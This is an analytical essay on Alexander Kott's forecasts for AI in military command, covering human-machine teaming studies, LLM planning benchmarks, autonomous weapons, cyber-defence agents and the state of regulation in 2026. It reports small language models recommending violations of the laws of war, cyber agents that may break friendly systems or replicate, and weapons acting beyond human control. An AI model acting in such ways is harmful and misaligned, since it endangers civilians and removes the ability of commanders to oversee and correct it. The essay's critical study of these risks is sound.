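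Kott and Stump hoped that machines could learn from plentiful data in peaceful settings and then adapt to the battlefield from a few examples. Kott told AFCEA that human feedback could cut the number of examples needed by "many orders of magnitude". In the U.S. Army's *Army scientists train machine learning models to wrangle dirty data* (2020), his laboratory also announced a training method that handled dirty and deceptive data better.

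### Who should do what in command

If neither people nor machines can handle the information alone, an army has to divide the work between them. In 2017, Kott and Alberts compared the abilities of people and machines, splitting sensemaking (working out what is going on and how to respond) into four activities.

| Function | What people do better | What machines do better |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Negotiate roles and build trust | Keep to stated goals and expose contradictions |
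| Control | Nothing that Kott and Alberts name | Adjust quickly and drop past decisions |
| Sensemaking: finding data | Notice unusual sources and clever deceptions | Search large volumes and spot conflicts |
| Sensemaking: understanding | Form a new picture when the old one fails | Match data to existing models |
| Sensemaking: prediction | Use experience and tell a convincing story | Calculate from all the relevant details |
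| Sensemaking: decision | Find unconventional answers and handle politics | Compare many options |
| Execution | Interpret orders and bargain over resources | Little yet, in 2017 |

In command, people are often vague about what they want, leave assumptions unspoken and pursue personal agendas. A machine would do none of this, but Kott and Alberts expected people to find it "difficult and infuriating" to give it the precise instructions it would need. People also constantly reorganise themselves informally, by setting up small groups or finding a new expert. Kott and Alberts suspected that the machines of 2017 would do this poorly, because people would not understand them well enough to trust or negotiate with them.

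Machines are best suited to control. When a plan breaks down, people take time to revise their understanding of the situation and may wait for a superior's approval. A machine can recalculate at once, but its speed makes it harder for people to follow and trust what it is doing.

In sensemaking, machines get most of the searching and calculating, because people tire, prefer familiar sources and look for evidence that supports what they already think. People are still needed to handle situations that fit no existing model and to explain decisions to those who carry them out. Execution goes mostly to people, because units have to coordinate their timing and share scarce resources, which often depends on favours, established trust and an understanding of what an order was meant to achieve.

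Kott and Alberts assign the search for data to machines, which is a weak point because they also expect machines to be worse at noticing "a clever deception hidden in the data". If the software discards the one odd report that would have revealed a trick, no person sees it. People could check a sample of what the software rejects, but that uses some of the attention the software was supposed to save. Kott and Alberts also call machines unbiased. This is hard to reconcile with Kott's own account of battlefield data, because a machine that learns from false or unrepresentative examples will repeat their errors.

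The comparison is mostly the judgement of two experienced people, who did not test it function by function. Their more durable general rule is that an army should give a decision to whoever is competent to make it, has the necessary information and can work with the others involved. Under that rule, the table can change as machines improve.

### What a mixed team needs

Kott wanted machines to be teammates, which requires more than answering questions. In 2018, question-answering software worked well with large, stable sources such as encyclopaedias, but not with fast-changing battlefield data that an enemy had distorted. It also didn't keep track of the conversation. In MeriTalk's *Army Chief Scientist Details Combat AI Considerations*, Kott gives the example of a home assistant that is asked the same question twice in a few minutes and can't tell that it has already answered. In a real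 dialogue, he said, people build "common knowledge, common intent" around a task. He thought there were workarounds but no solution yet.

Commanders also need to know why a machine recommends something; otherwise they can only accept or reject the recommendation blindly. Kott told AFCEA that his laboratory was taking part in a DARPA programme on explainable AI. The laboratory was also developing interfaces that make a machine's behaviour clear without a spoken explanation, much as people can often tell what a colleague is doing by watching.

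Soldiers and machines would need to understand each other. Kott pointed out that soldiers under extreme stress may behave differently from people in calmer conditions, so machines would have to recognise a soldier's state as well as their intent. He proposed training people and machines together in simulations with realistic enemies and civilians, which the video games of the time could not provide.

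Baker and colleagues offer some support for reading brain signals. They recorded participants' brain activity and trained software to judge from it whether an object was a target, even when the person had pressed the wrong button. Adding the software's judgments to the answers of the simulated groups of eight raised their accuracy with the fast, deceptive adviser from 74% to 82%. The improvement is useful but modest, and it came from analysing the recordings afterwards. Reading mental states also carries a risk, because a machine that tracks a commander's stress holds data an enemy would want for a model of that commander.

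People can trust computers too little as well as too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their computer system's correct identification of it as civilian. In their experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young civilians with a university background had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

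This suggests that future officers need not be especially gullible, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that military training made the difference, and they surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Their finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials is harder to interpret. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with.

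### Kott's limits on AI, checked against 2025 and 2026

Language models have made what Kott said about dialogue out of date. They can now work with a person on one task for hours, keep track of the conversation, ask for clarification and revise a plan. They can also take on a new task from written instructions or a few examples, which deals with much of the "dinky" problem, at least for tasks that resemble something in their training. They write fluent explanations, which Kott and Alberts expected to be hard for machines. But a machine can hold the kind of conversation Kott wanted and still have a false picture of the battle, and a fluent explanation may not give the real reasons for a recommendation.

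Machines have also become good at planning, at least in simulations. In DASH 3, a 2025 experiment in Las Vegas, seven teams of software developers worked with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle to produce courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and other support it would need. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. One initially sceptical operator described some of the machines' plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point for people to build on.

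That fits Kott and Alberts' view that machines would be good at comparing options. But this is the Air Force's own account, and it compares the best machine with typical human performance. Henley does not say how many operators took part or how many plans they made, and mentions no attempt by the simulated enemy to deceive the software. Organisers added the effects of weather by hand. In another test, DASH 2, AI made plans roughly 400 times faster than people, but not all of the plans would have worked, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted DASH 3 with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

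Deception is still a serious problem. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. One part of the test hid 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the tactical information, or added contradictory reports from sources that seemed credible. This severely damaged the models' decisions, which were scored on choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of their own forces. Newer models may well do better than those of March 2026. But contradictory reports are fairly mild compared with deception that an enemy has designed to fool a particular model.

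Li and colleagues also found a large gap between the best models and those that could run on small devices. The small models recommended breaking the laws of war in nearly 70% of relevant cases. Compressing models to fit on weaker hardware made their decisions much worse, although asking models to reason step by step reduced the legal violations. Kott expected the enemy to interfere with links to distant computers, and a soldier who lost that connection would have to rely on a much weaker model.

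## The dangers of leaving decisions to machines

When software can plan a battle in under a minute, the people who supervise it become the slowest part of the army. Participants in the 2015 workshop expected people to lose some authority as a result. Kott and colleagues wrote in the workshop report that the pace of battle would often force people to work "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". In that role, they could watch the machines and sometimes see their decisions and the reasons for them, but could act only in advance or after the fact.

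This is a weak version of being on the loop, because the supervisor can't step in while the machine acts. The supervisor can only give it instructions beforehand and deal with any damage afterward.

### Why people would leave the loop

In his workshop slides, Michael Zatman of SAZE Technologies compared future combat with high-speed share trading. By one estimate he cited, a connection one millisecond faster than its rivals' could earn a trading firm up to $100 million a year. He thought that by 2050, the time signals take to travel might make up most of an engagement fought with laser weapons. Light crosses the workshop's 100 km battlefield in a third of a millisecond, while a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen.

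Most fighting will be slower than that, but large numbers have a similar effect. Suppose 100 attack drones reach a unit within one minute, and an operator needs five seconds to approve a shot at each. One operator can approve 12 shots in that time, so the unit needs nine operators or a gun that fires without human approval.

The threat of jamming gives armies another reason to let weapons attack without human permission. A weapon that needs human permission can't attack when the enemy cuts its radio link, so an enemy with a good jammer could stop every such weapon at once.

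Machines may also become too hard to understand. Kott wrote in March 2018 that they would do things that seem inexplicable to people, and that direct control of them "becomes impossible". He allowed only one exception, the decision "whether to take a specific destructive action".

Workshop participants also thought people would become more willing to accept machine decisions, because they were getting used to them in everyday life and would come to see that machines sometimes decide better under stress or time pressure.

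### Kott's exception for force

Kott and colleagues assumed a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" when they predicted in their December 2015 magazine article that people would keep control of force. The wording comes from an open letter that AI and robotics researchers published that July through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology. The letter's signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race was virtually inevitable. They expected the weapons to become cheap, because they would need no rare materials, and to reach terrorists and dictators. Kott and colleagues wrote that they "fully share" the concern about an arms race.

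The workshop report, published a month before the letter, sets no such limit. It allows for "total autonomy", and for swarms that serve as "independent attack forces" under rules that change during the battle. A Defense One article about the report, reprinted in The Fiscal Times, contrasted this with military leaders' insistence that a human would always decide when to pull the trigger. People would now "play umpire, rather than pitcher". This comparison overstates human control, because an umpire rules on every pitch.

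The two texts differ partly because the workshop set policy and American rules aside, so participants described what a capable army could do, while the article took the law into account. The article expresses no more confidence than the workshop did that everyone would obey the law, and it calls the future positions of other countries unknowable. Greg Shannon of Carnegie Mellon University wrote more bluntly in his workshop slides that "the adversary will violate our limits."

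Kott repeated the assumption of a ban in March 2018 and, with Stump, in 2019. But in December 2018 he made the weaker claim that American munitions would comply with the Pentagon's own constraints, which allow some autonomous weapons. He also expected defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, to be autonomous.

His position on cyberattacks is less clear. In the March 2018 paper, munitions with "physical or cyber effects" stay under human control, yet in one caption autonomous agents perform most cyber actions, offensive as well as defensive. Both can be true if a person approves each operation and the agents carry it out, but Kott doesn't say so.

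### Whether the exception can hold

Speed and jamming affect the decision to fire at least as much as the decision where to send a sensor, so nothing in the forecast itself explains why people would keep control of force but lose control of most other things. That exception depends on law and restraint, and Kott concedes that "nobody can predict what other countries might decide". If one side lets its weapons choose targets and gains an advantage, the other will be under pressure to do the same. This is the arms race that the open letter warned about, and Kott's forecast of human control depends on his assumption that a ban will prevent it.

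The difficulty of understanding machines is a reason not to let them decide. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Kott infers from the same difficulty that direct control will become impossible, but that follows only if armies field the machines anyway.

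The best defence of Kott's view is that people can keep the important choice by making it early. He told AFCEA that his laboratory's planned munitions would avoid defences and coordinate their approach by themselves, but a human would select the target. If a commander chooses a supply depot and the munitions take 20 minutes to reach it through heavy jamming, nobody has to react in milliseconds, and the munitions need no radio link after launch. Against the 100 drones, an officer could not approve every shot in time, but could authorise a gun to shoot at small drones in one area for one hour.

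I think this reply works well for a fixed target and less well as the instruction gets broader. If the order is to attack any tank in a valley, the machine decides what counts as a tank. Civilians may also enter the depot during those 20 minutes, or its defenders may surrender. Kott expected rules of engagement to change rapidly, and a jammed munition would keep following the old ones. An army could make permission expire after a few minutes, but the enemy could then defeat the weapon by delaying it.

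Rules set in advance also have to be more precise than the vague goals that, according to Kott and Alberts, people tend to give. A human subordinate given a vague order can usually guess that the commander did not mean to include a school bus among the targets.

### What Kott accepts for cyber-defence agents

Kott does accept delegating decisions to the cyber-defence agent. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), he introduces a book on such agents, which grew out of a NATO research project. He argues that there will be too few human experts to protect every machine, that an attack may cut or fake the link to the available experts, and that some responses have to come within seconds. Much the same pressures remove people from other decisions.

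Because the agent must be able to delete or isolate software, it could also disable an important program, corrupt data or "break" the computer it is defending. Kott wants rules of engagement to limit destructive actions to the computer on which the agent runs. The agent could copy itself to another friendly computer only under exceptional conditions that people had specified. In exceptional cases it might have to call a human controller, switch to a safe mode or destroy itself. These measures do not remove the risk, and Kott argues that an army should weigh that risk against the losses it would suffer if the agent did nothing.

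Whether a cyber-defense agent reduces a force's losses depends on how often it is right about an attack. In an invented example, malware disables 30% of infected vehicles. The agent cuts this to 10%, but breaks the computers of 5% of the vehicles it acts on. If all 100 vehicles in a force are infected, the agent reduces the expected losses from 30 vehicles to about 15. If it suspects all 100 but only 10 are infected, it raises the expected losses from three vehicles to about six. Kott expects agents to act on suspected as well as confirmed attacks.

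*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), a NATO workshop report, links the risk of harm to a system's impact and reach, which for a weapon are the damage it can do and its range. An agent confined to one computer has a short reach, but an army would probably install the same agent on thousands of computers, and one fault could then break them all. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

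Kott thinks a person who can step in is unlikely to be an effective safeguard. He compares this person to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. The passenger is out of practice and will probably do worse than the software. He argues that a person is even less likely to succeed in cyber defence, because events happen too fast and there is too much data. He says people should instead set the agent's goals, choose its training examples and test it before use, then watch how it behaves and adjust its goals and limits without rushing.

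Kott argues by analogy, rather than from measurements, that a supervisor can't usefully interrupt a fast cyber agent. The claim is plausible, and if it is true, a supervisor probably can't usefully interrupt an equally fast weapon either. Having a human "on the loop" would then offer little protection, so nearly all the protection would have to come from the choice of target beforehand.

There is still good reason to treat the two cases differently. The agent acts on its own side's computers, and technicians can often repair what it breaks, but nobody can reverse a death. The difference is smaller when the computer controls a moving vehicle with people inside.

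### How well people supervise automated targeting

Human review of a machine's decisions helps only if the reviewer can notice a mistake. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers said had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and officers often checked little more than whether the target was a man. According to Abraham's sources, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

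If the officers' account is accurate, a human decision was required each time but provided very little control. Experimental results are less bleak, though they also show that it matters a great deal how people and machines work together. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets answered before seeing the AI's advice and rarely switched to a wrong answer in the easier rounds. In Baker and colleagues' study, participants saw the AI's verdict as they looked, and did much worse when a fast AI gave deceptive verdicts. The studies differ in other ways too, but it seems sensible to let people form a judgement before seeing the machine's, although a fast battle is expected to leave little time for this.

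Supervision may also fail in the situations that need it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) analyses a Dutch project on a dog-shaped robot with the abilities that the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years. They assumed that it would not need continuous supervision but would handle unpredictable events worse than people. If nobody is watching when something unexpected happens, the robot has to deal with it alone. The robot is unarmed because the Dutch defence ministry does not envisage arming such machines.

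### Dangers that Kott leaves aside

Kott writes at length about hacked machines, false data, misunderstandings between people and machines, and agents that damage friendly computers. Apart from the arms race, most of the dangers he describes could lead an army to lose equipment or a battle. His forecasts contain little about who is responsible when a weapon kills somebody unlawfully, or about weapons that start or widen a war by accident.

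The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case about responsibility in his paper *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argued that it is unfair to blame programmers who warned that the weapon might choose wrongly, or a commander who could not control its choice. Blaming the machine makes no sense, since nobody can punish it. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

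A commander who uses a weapon known to go wrong often seems reckless, and so responsible for its errors. This is less clear if the weapon errs once in 10,000 attacks. Kott's rule that a human selects the target would help, because the person who chose the depot is responsible for that choice, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if the munition mistakes a hospital for the depot. The workshop also forecast "micro-targeting", attacks on specific individuals located by mining their data. Participants listed lower detectability among its advantages, but this would also make it harder for investigators to trace an attack and assign blame for it.

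In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who attended the workshop, made the same comparison with share trading as Zatman, but to warn of escalation. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash in which American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of their losses in about half an hour. Scharre feared that rival countries' weapons could interact in similarly unexpected ways and start a "flash war". Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but no equivalent authority can stop armies in a crisis or reverse a missile strike.

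The argument that two machines could start a war by themselves rests on analogy, and no war is known to have started this way. Having humans choose targets would reduce the risk. But Kott exempts defensive systems, and a gun that shoots down a drone near a tense border may look like an attacker to the drone's owner.

### The rules in late 2026

The Pentagon issued the American rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits such weapons and does not require a human in the loop. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and must operate only for the time and in the area that the commanders and operators intend.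 Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews.

The 2012 version of the directive, which Kott and colleagues cite, also barred semi-autonomous armed drones and ground robots from picking new targets if they lost contact with their operators, as they might under jamming. This is close to Kott's own position. But he calls the restrictions "strong", which makes them sound more like a ban than they are. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2018) still listed as an open question whether the United States should develop fully autonomous weapons for its ground forces. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover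 the agents to which Kott would delegate most.

The meaning of "autonomous weapons" remains in dispute, and Tan argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump directed the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The new command would not by itself change who decides to fire, but it would give autonomous weapons a powerful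 sponsor inside the Pentagon.

No international ban on autonomous weapons exists. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries worldwide supported such rules and only about a dozen opposed them.

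The meeting ended with a pledge to hold further talks on new rules over the next two years, but left open whether any rules would be binding. Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia had blocked formal treaty negotiations. One diplomat told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Geo News, that a binding protocol "remains a possibility". Kott had assumed a ban and expressed doubt about what other countries would do, but by 2026 his own government was among those resisting a ban.
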